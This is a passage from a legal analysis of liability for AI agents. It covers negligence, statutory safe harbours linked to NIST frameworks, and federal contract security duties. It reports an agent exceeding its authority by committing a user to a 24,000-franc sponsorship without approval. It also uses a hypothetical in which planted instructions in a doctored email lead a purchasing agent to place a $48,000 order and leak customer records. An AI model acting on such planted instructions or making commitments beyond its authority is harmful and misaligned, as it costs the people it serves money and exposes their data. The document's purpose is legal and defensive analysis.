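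The third row is the most damaging for the distributor. Withdrawing access that the agent doesn't need takes little more than an administrator's time. The distributor could defend not buying an expensive control, but it would struggle to explain why it left that access in place.

The formula counts the customers' losses as well as the distributor's. A company that considers only its own legal bills and lost sales may decide that a control isn't worth the money when a court would say it was. Tschider writes more generally in *Locking Down “Reasonable” Cybersecurity Duty* that organisations regularly analyse risk but may not understand which practices a court will consider reasonable.

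The percentages here are invented, and a real distributor would have trouble finding better ones. The two sides' experts would probably disagree about how often a doctored email succeeds. NIST's documents would be more useful for establishing whether a suitable control was available and what it would have prevented.

### Drafts, blog posts and later texts

The customers may try to use a draft or a blog post as evidence, though the judge can exclude it if it would mislead the jury more than help it. A public blog post by NIST staff is decent evidence that a danger was known, but poor evidence that the industry had accepted a particular solution. The distributor's expert would point out that the November catalogue of attacks was a draft and that the August post had no formal outside review.

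The most useful NIST document for the customers may therefore be its older catalogue of security controls. The least-privilege control, AC-6, is final, and the customers could use it to argue that the agent had more access to the database than it needed, without relying on anything NIST wrote about AI agents.

Timing also limits how the customers can use the newer documents. A court judges the distributor by what a reasonable company knew or should have known when the loss happened. If the doctored email arrived in June 2026, the customers could cite NIST's January notice about planted instructions to show what the distributor should have known, but not the August post. They might still use the post to show that better controls were technically possible in June, since some of the methods Fisher and Galluzzo recommended already existed.

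Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, plaintiffs can't use safety improvements that a distributor makes after the loss to prove that it was negligent. They may use them for some other purposes, such as proving that an improvement was feasible if the distributor disputes that. The distributor therefore shouldn't delay moving its spending limit into the payment system for fear of appearing to admit fault.

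### Whether published warnings make an attack foreseeable

The distributor would probably argue that a criminal caused the leak. UPMC made the same argument in *Dittman*, and it failed. The court applied the rule that a third party's crime doesn't excuse a careless company that should have realised its conduct would give a criminal the opportunity. A lower court had noted that the employees didn't allege any specific threat against UPMC, but the supreme court let the claim proceed because the alleged weaknesses were the kind a cybercriminal might exploit.

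Judge Glenn took a similar view in the Cloudflare case. He wrote that under New York law, a defendant's negligence only has to be a substantial factor in the harm, and other people's acts don't break the chain of causation if the risk of them was foreseeable.

The distributor could have predicted the general method that NIST described in January, but not the exact email it received. Some scholars, including the law professor Anat Lior, think it is enough that failures of this general kind are foreseeable. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, accepts that general foreseeability helps to establish a duty of care but says it doesn't help a court divide the blame between a user and a developer.

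Not reading the Federal Register doesn't fully excuse a small distributor, because the test is what a reasonable company in its position should have known. A company that gives software the power to spend money can be expected to ask about the software's known weaknesses. The software vendor would find it even harder to plead ignorance. But a warning proves only that the distributor should have considered the risk. The customers must also show that the distributor failed to take a precaution worth its cost.

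### Purely financial losses

Even a careless company may escape a negligence claim if the only harm is financial. Under the economic loss doctrine, courts in many states refuse to award damages for negligence if nobody was injured and no property was damaged. Business groups told the court in *Dittman* that most jurisdictions apply the doctrine broadly.

The Pennsylvania court chose a narrower version of the economic loss doctrine. A plaintiff must sue under the contract if the defendant's duty exists only because of that contract, but can recover purely financial losses in negligence if the duty exists independently. UPMC's duty to protect its employees' data didn't depend on a contract, so the doctrine didn't bar their claim.

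This distinction could affect the distributor's customers differently. Many are probably shops and other businesses that buy under written contracts, and a court might limit them to claims under those contracts. According to Law360's *Judge* (2024), a federal judge in New Jersey let an online retailer continue with contract claims against its software supplier over a data breach, but rejected its negligence claim because it hadn't shown any duty beyond the contract. A sole trader's employee whose bank details were in the same database has no contract with the distributor, so they might have a better negligence claim.

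A contract can also reduce the damages in a case that goes forward. The case digest *Negligence* (2026) reports a Massachusetts lawsuit between two companies, Cavalry and Winslow, over a ransomware attack. The judge let all but one of Cavalry's claims proceed but warned that a contract clause excluding consequential damages for lost data seriously restricted those claims.

The answer may differ between customers in the same lawsuit. In the Change Healthcare case, the judge applied Minnesota's rules for choosing between states' laws and concluded that each patient's home-state law governs that patient's negligence claim. A distributor that sells in 20 states could face up to 20 versions of the economic loss doctrine after one leak.

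### Proposals for a standard of care for agents

Some scholars want a more specific test than reasonable care. Yao proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard, mainly for developers, with four requirements. An agent should:

1. Describe any high-risk action and get confirmation before taking it.
2. Show how certain it is and where its information came from.
3. Check during long tasks that it is still doing what the user wanted.
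4. Keep records that nobody can secretly alter.

One of Yao's examples resembles the distributor's order. A man asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship for 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He said he couldn't pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. Yao compares the agent to an independent contractor, who decides how to do a job once the client sets the goal. On that view, the man isn't automatically responsible for a commitment he never approved, but the company may be responsible because it let the agent make such commitments without a spending cap or confirmation.

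This would help the distributor only to a limited extent. It bought the agent as a customer, but it also gave the agent access to the mailbox, the ordering system and the database, so it looks much more like a deployer than the man in the Davos case did. A court that follows the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* would also reject the comparison with a contractor, because it would treat the agent as the distributor's tool.

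Yao would look at the two losses separately. The $48,000 order is somewhat related to restocking a warehouse, so Yao would ask who controlled the agent's methods and whether anyone approved the purchase. Sending customer records to a stranger has no obvious connection with restocking, so Yao might call it "autonomous drift", for which developers would be strictly liable, meaning liable without proof of carelessness. But none of Yao's four main examples involves instructions planted by an outsider, and it seems odd to hold only the developer responsible when the distributor had left the database open.

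*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes a method for courts to examine evidence after harm has occurred. A court would infer how careful the people behind an agent were from its "safety architecture", and use a diagram of cause and effect to divide responsibility among developers, deployers and users. In the distributor's case, the court would see a spending limit in the prompt but none in the payment system. It would still have to decide whether a reasonable distributor would have added one there, and NIST's guidance could help it decide.

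Yao's proposal gives companies clearer instructions in advance, and many of its features overlap with what Fisher and Galluzzo recommend. It also has the weakness they saw in frequent approval requests. Yao acknowledges this weakness, calls for experiments, and says the framework has not yet been tested against court decisions.

Other scholars would rely less on proof of carelessness. Yao cites law professor David Vladeck, who argued in 2014 that strict liability may be the only stable way to allocate responsibility for advanced AI. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) similarly proposes making users strictly liable under criminal law for an agent's crimes when the risk was common knowledge. Under strict civil liability, the distributor's customers would no longer need a NIST document to prove a breach, but they would still have to prove their losses.

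## Statutory defences for companies that follow a recognised framework

A statute that rewards companies for following a framework can give them firmer protection than they get in an ordinary negligence case. Several legislatures have passed such statutes for NIST frameworks, but those frameworks predate NIST's work on agents.

### Three kinds of protection

A safe harbour is a rule that protects a company from some liability if the company meets stated conditions. Lawyers use the term loosely for three main forms of protection, which differ in who has to prove what and in how much they protect the company.

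A company that relies on an affirmative defence has to prove it. Suppose customers show that the distributor's carelessness exposed their records. The distributor can still win if it proves that it ran the kind of security programme the statute describes, but it loses if the evidence on that point is evenly balanced.

Under a rebuttable presumption, a court assumes something in the company's favour unless the other side disproves it. Colorado's first AI law contained one. According to the summary of the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a court would presume that a developer had used reasonable care if the developer had taken certain steps, such as giving deployers specified information about the system.

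A mitigating factor gives a company the least protection. The company has still broken the law, and its good practices can only reduce the penalty. The judge or agency may also decide that those practices don't justify a reduction.

### The Texas defence

The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to companies that develop or deploy AI systems in Texas, among others. It prohibits only a short list of uses, and most of the prohibitions depend on intent. For example, a company may not deploy AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected group, and evidence that a system has worse results for one group is not enough on its own to prove that intent. The act also expands the state's powers to investigate, as Ferraro and Saber (2025) point out in *Texas Just Created A New Model for State AI Regulation*.

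The attorney general enforces the act, and private citizens can't sue over violations. Before suing, the attorney general must give the company written notice and wait 60 days. If the company fixes the problem in that time, documents the fix and changes its policies where necessary, the state can't sue. Otherwise the penalty is $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation that the company could have fixed and $80,000 to $200,000 for one that it couldn't. A continuing violation can cost up to $40,000 a day.

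Under one of the act's defences, a company is not liable if it discovers its own violation through feedback, through testing, by following a state agency's guidelines, or through an internal review. A company that relies on an internal review must also substantially comply with the "most recent version" of NIST's Generative AI Profile, or with another nationally or internationally recognised framework for managing AI risks. The other three routes don't require a framework. Following NIST's guidance therefore doesn't protect a company by itself, because the company must also discover the violation.

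NIST published the profile in July 2024 as a supplement to the AI RMF. The legislature did not define "substantially complies", and the phrase is hard to apply to the profile, which consists of about 200 suggested actions that organisations can select from. A court might ask whether the company took most of the actions relevant to its business, or it might apply a much harder test and ask whether the company skipped the one action that would have prevented the violation.

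The act also gives every defendant a rebuttable presumption that it used reasonable care as the act requires, whether or not it follows a framework. The value of this presumption is unclear, since most of the prohibitions concern what a company intended rather than how careful it was.

None of this helps the distributor with its two losses, the $48,000 order and the leak. It intended neither, so the attorney general would probably have no violation to pursue. The NIST defence works only against the attorney general's claim for penalties, so the distributor couldn't use it against the supplier's contract claim or the customers' negligence claim.

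The profile may be more useful to companies during an investigation. After a consumer complaint, the attorney general can demand a description of an AI system's purpose, data, known limitations, monitoring and safeguards. A company that has worked through the profile should already have most of this information in writing.

### Colorado's defence and its removal

Colorado gave NIST a larger role in its 2024 act, which required developers and deployers of "high-risk" AI systems to use reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination. The Colorado General Assembly's *SB205* (2024), the last amended text before the governor signed the act, contains an affirmative defence with two conditions. The company had to discover and cure the violation through feedback, adversarial testing or internal review. It also had to comply with the latest version of the AI RMF and with ISO/IEC 42001, an international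 standard for managing AI. Alternatively, it could meet the second condition by complying with another recognised framework at least as strict as the act, or with a framework that the attorney general had designated.

The Colorado defence was harder to establish than the Texas one. A Colorado company had to follow a recognised framework regardless of how it found the violation, and it also had to fix the violation. The Texas defence doesn't mention a fix, although a Texas company has good reason to make one within the 60 days.

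In 2025, Colorado's legislature postponed the act but kept its reference to the AI RMF. Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* gives the original start date as February 2026 and the later one as 30 June 2026. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), does not mention NIST or any risk framework.

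The replacement takes effect on 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it. The repeal takes effect the same day, so the 2024 act and its NIST defence seem to have remained law in the second half of 2026. This had little practical effect because only the attorney general could enforce the act, and he had confirmed that he wouldn't do so that summer, as Lowenstein Sandler reports.

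The legislature also dropped the duty of reasonable care, the annual impact assessments and the mandatory risk-management programme, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*. The firm considers the loss of the affirmative defences less significant than it appears. A company does have less need for a defence when the duty it might have breached no longer exists.

The new law covers automated tools that materially influence decisions about a person's access to things such as jobs, housing, loans, insurance or health care. Deployers must tell people about the tool, explain an unfavourable decision within 30 days, and offer human review where commercially reasonable. An agent that ranks job applicants would fall under the law, but the distributor's purchasing agent would not.

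A Colorado company that breaks the new law usually gets 60 days to correct the violation. If a violation is discovered during an enforcement action, the court may treat a cure within 60 days of written notice as a mitigating factor. These cure provisions expire in 2030. Compliance with the new law is no defence under any other law, so an employer that gives every required notice can still lose a discrimination case.

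Polis signed the replacement 11 weeks after Loring and Lee cited the old act as a precedent. A legislature can evidently remove a NIST framework from a statute as easily as it can add one, and a company that had adopted the AI RMF only for the Colorado defence would have wasted much of the effort.

### Ohio's defence for data breaches

The older cybersecurity laws offer the distributor more protection. Ohio's 2018 law, set out in full in the Ohio Revised Code's *Businesses Maintaining Recognized Cybersecurity Programs*, gives companies an affirmative defence to tort claims that poor security led to a data breach. Negligence is the most common such claim.

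The company must create, maintain and comply with a written cybersecurity programme that reasonably conforms to a listed framework. The listed frameworks include NIST's CSF, SP 800-171 and SP 800-53, which is NIST's main catalogue of controls. The programme's appropriate scale depends on the company's size and resources, the sensitivity of its data, and the cost of security tools.

Suppose customers sue the distributor in Ohio, and the distributor's written programme adopts SP 800-53, including AC-6, its least-privilege control. If the agent ran on the purchasing manager's login and could open the whole customer database, the customers would argue that the distributor hadn't complied with its own programme. The distributor would have a strong defence if the agent had its own credential and could look up only one customer at a time, even if an outsider tricked the agent into sending a few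 records.

The defence covers only some leaks. Ohio defines a data breach as unauthorised access to and acquisition of data that creates a material risk of identity theft or other fraud. Leaking a list of business addresses probably wouldn't qualify. The parties might also dispute whether anyone had unauthorised access, because the distributor had allowed its agent into the database and the outsider never logged in.

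The defence does not cover the supplier's claim for the $48,000 order because it is a contract claim. It also does not cover claims by business customers whose written contracts promised a certain level of security.

Texas has a weaker law for small companies, the Texas Business and Commerce Code's *Cybersecurity Program* (2025). It protects businesses with fewer than 250 employees, and only from exemplary damages, which courts award to punish a defendant. A small distributor that qualified would still have to pay for its customers' actual losses. The requirements increase with company size, from little more than password policies and staff training for companies with fewer than 20 employees to conformity with a recognised framework such as the CSF for those with 100 or more.

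### Credit under the federal health law

The U.S. Congress' *H. R. 7898* (2020), which became law in January 2021, makes security practices a mitigating factor in health care. It applies to organisations under the federal health-privacy rules and to the contractors that handle patient data for them. When the Department of Health and Human Services decides on a fine, an audit or a settlement over security violations, it must consider whether the organisation had "recognized security practices" in place for at least the previous 12 months.

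Good practices may reduce a fine, end an audit early or soften the terms of a settlement. The department can't use this law to increase a fine because an organisation lacked them. But an organisation that has them can still face a penalty for breaking the security rules. The trade magazine For The Record advises against calling the law a safe harbour because the term could confuse organisations.

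This law could matter to the distributor if it sold home medical supplies and handled patient records for a hospital. A long-standing CSF programme might count in the distributor's favour even if the purchasing agent was new, as long as the programme covered the agent. Adopting a programme for the first time after the leak would be too late.

### Whether new guidance on agents counts automatically

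Because NIST revises its documents, most of these laws refer to the newest version of the document they name. They therefore cover revisions of that document but not a new document with a different title.

| Law | NIST material it recognises | Rule for revisions | Would a separate NIST text on agents count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas AI act | Generative AI Profile | Most recent version, no time to adapt | Only as another recognised AI risk framework |
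| Colorado's 2024 act (replaced from January 2027) | AI RMF, together with ISO/IEC 42001 | Latest version, no time to adapt | Only as another recognised framework at least as strict as the act, or if the attorney general designated it |
| Ohio cybersecurity law | CSF, SP 800-171, SP 800-53 | Current version, one year to adapt | No, unless NIST adds it to a listed document |
| Texas small-business law | The same three | Current version, at least one year to adapt | Possibly, as a similar cybersecurity framework |
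| Federal health law | Practices developed under one section of NIST's statute | None | Possibly, depending on the authority NIST used |

If NIST rewrote the Generative AI Profile to cover agents, a company relying on the defence in the Texas AI act would apparently need to comply with the new text on the day it was published. To count for the defence, a separate NIST document on agents would have to qualify as a recognised risk-management framework, and nothing NIST had issued on agents by early December 2026 fits that description well. The November catalogue of attacks is a draft, and the October practices deal only with incidents.

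Under Ohio's law, it is harder to say whether the control overlays count as part of SP 800-53. NIST builds them from that catalogue but publishes them separately, so a court would probably treat an overlay as advice on how to apply the catalogue, not as part of it. If NIST added a new control for agents to the catalogue itself, companies that rely on SP 800-53 would have a year to conform.

Under the health law, whether NIST's agent guidance counts depends on which of its legal powers NIST used to write it. The law recognises practices that NIST developed under section 2(c)(15) of the NIST Act, which covers voluntary standards for reducing cyber risks to critical infrastructure. NIST's January notice on agents cited all of subsection (c), along with a separate section on AI. A hospital could argue that guidance resulting from the notice qualifies, and the department could reply that NIST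 wrote it under its AI powers. Because of the 12-month rule, a hospital that adopted the October practices when they came out could not claim credit for them until October 2027.

References to future versions also give NIST some influence over state law. When the White House ordered changes to the AI RMF in July 2025, it in effect ordered changes to the conditions of Colorado's defence. Courts in some states object when a legislature adopts an outside body's future rules, though they may object less when those rules define an optional defence rather than a duty.

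An older framework can still protect a company that uses agents, since none of these laws excludes agents. The protection depends on whether the framework addresses the failure that occurred. SP 800-53 covers excessive access, whatever kind of software has it. The Generative AI Profile warns about planted instructions, but it was written when most companies used generative AI to produce text, and it has much less on what an agent may buy or send. The distributor could probably have followed most of the profile and still left its spending limit in the prompt.

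### The European presumption of conformity

The European Union's AI Act gives companies no comparable legal benefit for following NIST's guidance. A high-risk AI system is presumed to comply with the Act if it meets harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request and the Commission lists in the EU's Official Journal. The presumption covers only the requirements that the standards address. If suitable standards are missing, the Commission can adopt its own specifications with the same effect.

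The act treats recruitment systems as high-risk. An American company that sells a recruitment agent in Europe could include its NIST work in its technical evidence, but it would not benefit from the presumption and would still have to show that the agent meets each legal requirement. The presumption would matter much less to the distributor, because its purchasing agent would probably not count as high-risk.

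The European standards are also unfinished. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) found that only the draft on quality management had completed its public consultation by January; those on risk management and cybersecurity, among others, had not. The standards bodies were aiming to finish in the fourth quarter of 2026 and had shortened their procedure for six of the most delayed drafts.

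Neither the AI Act nor the draft standards use "agent" as a legal category. Nannini and colleagues think the act's general requirements apply to agents anyway, and that its cybersecurity rules call for controls outside the model that limit an agent's privileges. The distributor's payment-system limit is one such control. They also cite a report by The Future Society, a policy organisation, that concluded the standards would probably not fully address the risks from agents. A company could therefore obtain the presumption and still have an unsafe agent, as it could with the American defences.

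### Federal pre-emption and the pending bills

Congress can override (pre-empt) state law. If it overrode the Texas AI act, companies would lose the NIST defence but would no longer face the penalties it protects them from. Governor Greg Abbott wrote in the statement he filed with the signed act (Texas Legislature, 2025) that if federal law came to prohibit states from enforcing AI rules, he would tell Texas agencies to make sure the state didn't lose federal funding. Ohio's defence would probably be safer because it is part of a general cybersecurity law.

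President Trump's December 2025 order did not itself override any state law, and members of Congress then tried legislation. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft that would preempt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July they backed the FRONTIER Act, which would set uniform national rules on audits and incident reports for developers of the most advanced models, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). By mid-September, none of the 11 AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

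By December the leading proposals had moved away from pre-emption. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three: Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and a draft of the SAFE AI Act. None would override stronger state laws. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, which includes NIST, to set up evaluations of advanced AI, and would let the government block dangerous models.

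Such a regulator could adopt NIST's tests and give them legal force, which NIST can't do. But the evaluations concern advanced models, not a distributor's purchasing software, so the bills probably wouldn't require the distributor to follow NIST's advice on agent logins or spending limits.

### The case for these defences and the case against

Supporters of statutory defences want to give companies a reason to improve their security before anything goes wrong. According to the law firm Rutan & Tucker, nearly two dozen states already threatened companies with fines or lawsuits for poor data security when Ohio passed its law. A company in those states could spend heavily on security and still not know whether a court would find it reasonable. Ohio listed specific frameworks and gave companies that followed one of them a defence in court.

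A similar argument now applies to agents. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on insuring agents, calls for governments to recognise effective private standards in regulatory guidance or procurement and to make the law less uncertain. A statutory defence tied to tested controls for agents would partly serve these aims. It would also give software vendors a reason to build those controls into their products, because customers would ask for them.

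These defences offer less certainty than the argument assumes. NIST doesn't certify companies against its frameworks, and the law firm Vorys warned in *Ohio Enacts Cybersecurity Safe Harbor Law for Data Breach Litigation* that conformity might therefore be difficult to prove. The distributor would need an expert, the customers would hire another, and a court could take a long time to decide whether the defence applied. Rutan & Tucker wrote that it was not yet clear whether the Ohio approach would work.

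Critics also worry about paper compliance, in which a company writes the policies a framework requires and changes little else. The distributor might have an excellent written access policy while its agent used the manager's password. The Ohio legislature anticipated this and required companies to comply with their programmes as well as write them. But a court examines a programme only after a breach, and customers may struggle to find out what the company did day to day. If the court accepts the paperwork too readily, the customers bear losses that a careless company caused.

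Outsiders may find it hard to tell whether a company has good controls or only good paperwork. Trout and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their policyholders managed AI risks adequately. In another survey, only one in five businesses reported having a mature way of governing autonomous agents. The surveys asked different people different questions, so the gap is only weak evidence that underwriters misjudge controls. But underwriters have money at stake and more access to a company's records than most plaintiffs, so if they struggle to judge its controls, plaintiffs probably would too.

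The risk of paper compliance is greater with the Texas AI act than with Ohio's law, because "substantially complies" in the Texas act refers to a long list of suggestions, many about policies and documentation. SP 800-53 is easier to check. An auditor can log in as the agent and see whether it can open the customer database. A legislature writing a defence for companies that deploy agents would do better to use NIST's overlays than a general risk framework, provided NIST finishes them and the statute gives companies time to adapt to each revision.

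## Contract promises: federal procurement, suppliers and insurers

A customer can make a NIST document legally binding on a supplier, without new legislation, by naming it in a contract the supplier signs. Lawyers call this incorporation by reference, because it makes a separate text part of the contract without copying it out. The text can be a voluntary guideline or even a draft, as long as the contract identifies it clearly.

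Suppose a hospital buys cleaning supplies from the distributor under a contract that requires it to apply AC-6, the least-privilege control in SP 800-53, to any agent that can open the hospital's account. If the purchasing agent has more access than it needs and the hospital's records leak, the hospital can sue for breach of contract. The hospital must prove its loss, but not that the distributor was careless. The distributor can't argue that the control cost more than it was worth, as it could in a negligence case, because it promised to apply the control.

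### How SP 800-171 became a contract duty

Defence contracts can make NIST guidance mandatory. SP 800-171 describes how contractors should protect sensitive but unclassified government information, such as drawings of a military part. A standard clause in defence contracts, *252.204-7012 Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* (2024), requires contractors to follow it. Under a related provision in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, a company also represents that it will implement SP 800-171 by submitting an offer.

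The clause adds several duties to the NIST text. A contractor must report a cyber incident within 72 hours of discovering it and preserve images of the affected systems for at least 90 days. If it stores the information with an outside cloud provider, it must ensure that the provider's security is equivalent to a federal standard for cloud services. It must also put the same clause into any subcontract that involves the information, so a small machine shop may have these duties even if it has never dealt with the Defense Department.

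The clause lets a contractor ask in writing to vary from SP 800-171. The contractor may skip a requirement if the department's chief information officer agrees that it doesn't apply or that another measure works equally well.

The standard wording requires contractors to follow the version of the NIST document in effect when the department invites bids, so Revision 3, published in May 2024, would have changed the duties in every new contract. The department avoided this with a class deviation, an approved departure from its usual contract rules. ND-ISAC's *Class Deviation—Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* explains that contractors must comply with Revision 2 instead of whichever version is current. More than two years later, the department still enforces Revision 2.

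### CMMC and its suspended second phase

The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) programme checks whether contractors do what the clause requires. The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, requires companies to hold a CMMC level to win contracts that involve protected information. At Level 1, a company assesses itself every year against 15 basic requirements. At Level 2, it assesses itself every three years against the 110 requirements of SP 800-171, and a company official affirms every year that the company still complies. Level 3 adds 24 requirements from NIST SP 800-172, according to Morgan Lewis' *CMMC in Effect* (2026).

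A company's score on SP 800-171 starts at 110 and falls by one, three or five points for each missing requirement, depending on how dangerous the gap is. The lowest possible score is -203. A company with a few gaps can get conditional Level 2 status and then has 180 days to fix them, but it generally can't postpone a requirement worth more than one point.

The department planned to introduce outside checks in stages:

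| Phase | Planned start | What it adds | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 November 2025 | Self-assessments at Levels 1 and 2 | In force |
| 2 | 10 November 2026 | Level 2 assessments by accredited outside firms | Suspended since 13 July 2026 |
| 3 | 10 November 2027 | Level 3 assessments by the government | On hold while the programme stays in Phase 1 |

The Department of War announced the suspension in *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026). A companion memo told contracting officers to remove the outside-assessment requirements from solicitations and existing contracts, according to the law blog Byte Back (2026). By September the department had received over 1,100 responses to its request for comments, and more than half of respondents supported the pause, SC Media reported in *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). Many said the programme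 cost small businesses too much. In late October a task force outlined short- and medium-term changes, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026).

The suspension left the duty to follow SP 800-171 in place but removed a check that would have caught mistakes before a contractor sent an invoice. Contractors now rely mostly on their own scores, with some government assessments.

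A defence contractor with a badly configured agent may already be breaking its contract. SP 800-171 limits system access to authorised users and "processes acting on behalf of authorized users", a phrase that describes a purchasing agent well. It also requires least privilege and the ability to trace actions to individual users. If the distributor held protected drawings and its agent used the manager's login on the same system, it would probably fail both requirements, which are worth three points each. It would still score 104 out of 110, but it wouldn't qualify for Level 2 because it couldn't postpone either fix.

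### False statements about compliance

A contractor that breaks its security promise may have to pay damages or lose the contract. The risk is larger if it knew about the problem and kept sending invoices, because the False Claims Act penalises companies that knowingly submit false claims for government money. According to the National Law Review, each invoice in a cybersecurity case can become a false claim if the contractor has promised to follow the rules and knows it isn't following them. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth, but not an honest mistake in a score. The false statement must also be material, meaning that it could influence the government's decision to pay.

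MORSECORP, a defence contractor in Massachusetts, agreed to pay $4.6 million in 2025. According to the Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*, the company admitted that it had reported a score of 104 in January 2021. A consultant told it in July 2022 that the real score was -142. MORSECORP did not correct the figure until June 2023, three months after it received a government subpoena. The consultant's report made the company's position much worse, because MORSECORP could hardly say afterwards that it believed the old score.

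In June 2026, the Alabama contractor LOGZONE agreed to pay $507,144 to settle claims under the False Claims Act. The company had given itself a perfect score of 110, according to the National Law Review's *LOGZONE Inc.’s $507,144 FCA Settlement* (2026). The Department of Justice's *Alabama Defense Contractor Agrees to Pay $507,144* reports that government assessors gave it a score of -170. The department described the claims as allegations only.

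Honeywell Aerospace settled with the government in August 2026 for $2,042,518.80, without admitting liability. In the Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2026), the government contended that two of the company's networks had not complied with SP 800-171 between April 2020 and December 2023. The settlement was 2.1 times the $972,628 counted as restitution. Honeywell also paid $350,000 towards the legal costs of the whistleblower who brought the case, and the government gave the whistleblower 18.4% of the settlement. Honeywell may not charge any of these costs to its government contracts. The agreement leaves the government free to prosecute the company or bar it from future contracts.

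The documents on these three cases mention no stolen data. Under the False Claims Act, the government can recover money because it paid for security it didn't get, even if no hacker found the weakness. Whistleblowers also have a strong financial reason to come forward. In another case, a former Raytheon engineering director received $1,512,000 from an $8.4 million settlement covering work on 29 contracts and subcontracts, according to the Department of Justice's *Raytheon Companies and Nightwing Group to Pay $8.4M*.

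Small suppliers are also at risk. The Department of Justice's *Illinois Precision Machining Company Agrees to Pay $421,234* concerns Swiss Automation, which machined parts for larger defence contractors. The government alleged that the company failed to protect the drawings and caused the submission of false claims. If the distributor sells to a defence contractor and falsely confirms that its systems meet SP 800-171, it could face a similar allegation.

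Settlements are weak evidence of how a court would apply the law, because companies often settle to avoid the cost of a trial. But they show what the government is willing to pursue. In *Honeywell settlement shows FCA risk for NIST 800-171 gap*, Wulf, Belk and Tarosky (2026) treat liability under the False Claims Act (FCA) as a continuing risk for contractors with gaps in their NIST 800-171 compliance.

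### Federal rules that could carry agent guidance into contracts

Unlike NIST's work on agents, SP 800-171 was final, contained requirements that an assessor could count, and had a large buyer that wanted it. The control overlays come closest to SP 800-171, but NIST hasn't finished them.

Four federal instruments could nevertheless bring agent guidance into contracts:

| Instrument | Status in early December 2026 | Whom it affects |
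|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP, the federal cloud-security programme | In force | Cloud providers that serve agencies |
| White House budget office memoranda on AI, 2025 | In force for agencies | Suppliers, through agencies' contracts |
| General Services Administration (GSA) clause on language models | In force as a deviation since 19 October; formal rulemaking still to come | Contractors whose contracts include it |
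| AI security section of the defence authorisation act for 2026 | Final law that directs the Defense Department to act | Contractors, once the department puts requirements in their contracts |

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) reviews the security of cloud services before agencies use them. Its requirements come from SP 800-53, so a software company that sells agencies a purchasing agent as a cloud service already has to apply least privilege. If NIST added a control for agents to SP 800-53, FedRAMP could require it, and cloud providers would have to follow it to keep their federal customers. The distributor might benefit even if it sells nothing to the government, because vendors often sell the same product to private companies.

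In April 2025 the White House Office of Management and Budget issued M-25-21, on how agencies use AI, and M-25-22, on how they buy it. M-25-21 requires agencies to test, monitor and provide human oversight for "high-impact" AI, such as a system that largely decides who receives a benefit. M-25-22 covers procurement issues including data rights and avoiding dependence on one vendor. M-26-04, issued in December 2025, requires contract terms on the accuracy and political neutrality of language models. These memoranda bind agencies, which then ask suppliers for the documents and promises they need, but they don't generally require suppliers to follow NIST's agent publications.

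GSA, which runs many of the contracts agencies use to buy ordinary goods and software, first circulated a draft AI clause in January 2026, according to Holland & Knight (2026). Its March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), covered contracts for AI capabilities generally. In June, GSA published a version focused on government data in large language models, the type of model behind most agents. The June version dropped a proposed licence letting the government use a contractor's AI system for "any lawful Government purpose", according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). It also gave contractors written notice and a chance to fix problems before GSA could terminate a contract for cause.

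The June draft applied to commercial products and services as well as custom software, according to Parker Poe's *General Services Administration Proposes New AI Data Safeguarding* (2026). PubKGroup, which covers government contracting, reported that the draft would ban training models with government data, restrict access, and require notice of incidents within 72 hours. It also noted exceptions for language models embedded in commercial products and for incidental uses.

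GSA issued the clause at the start of October as a deviation, which allowed it to use the wording in contracts before making a formal rule (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). The effective date was 19 October, according to *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026). GSA could still change the wording in the rulemaking, although the law firm Wiley called it final in the title of *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) reported that some commenters on the drafts were relieved to have a text but still worried about how it would work.

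If the distributor sells cleaning products to agencies under a GSA contract, its agent may read orders that contain delivery addresses and contact names. The clause could therefore matter even though the distributor doesn't sell AI, so the distributor should check whether its contract contains the clause and whether an exception applies.

Section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for 2026, which became law in December 2025, requires the Defense Department to develop a security framework for the AI it buys, drawing on NIST's publications and building on existing programmes such as CMMC. This is the closest match to the history of SP 800-171, since it combines a large buyer, a NIST source and an existing system of checks. But the department has since suspended CMMC's outside assessments because of their burden on small companies, and adding AI requirements would increase that burden.

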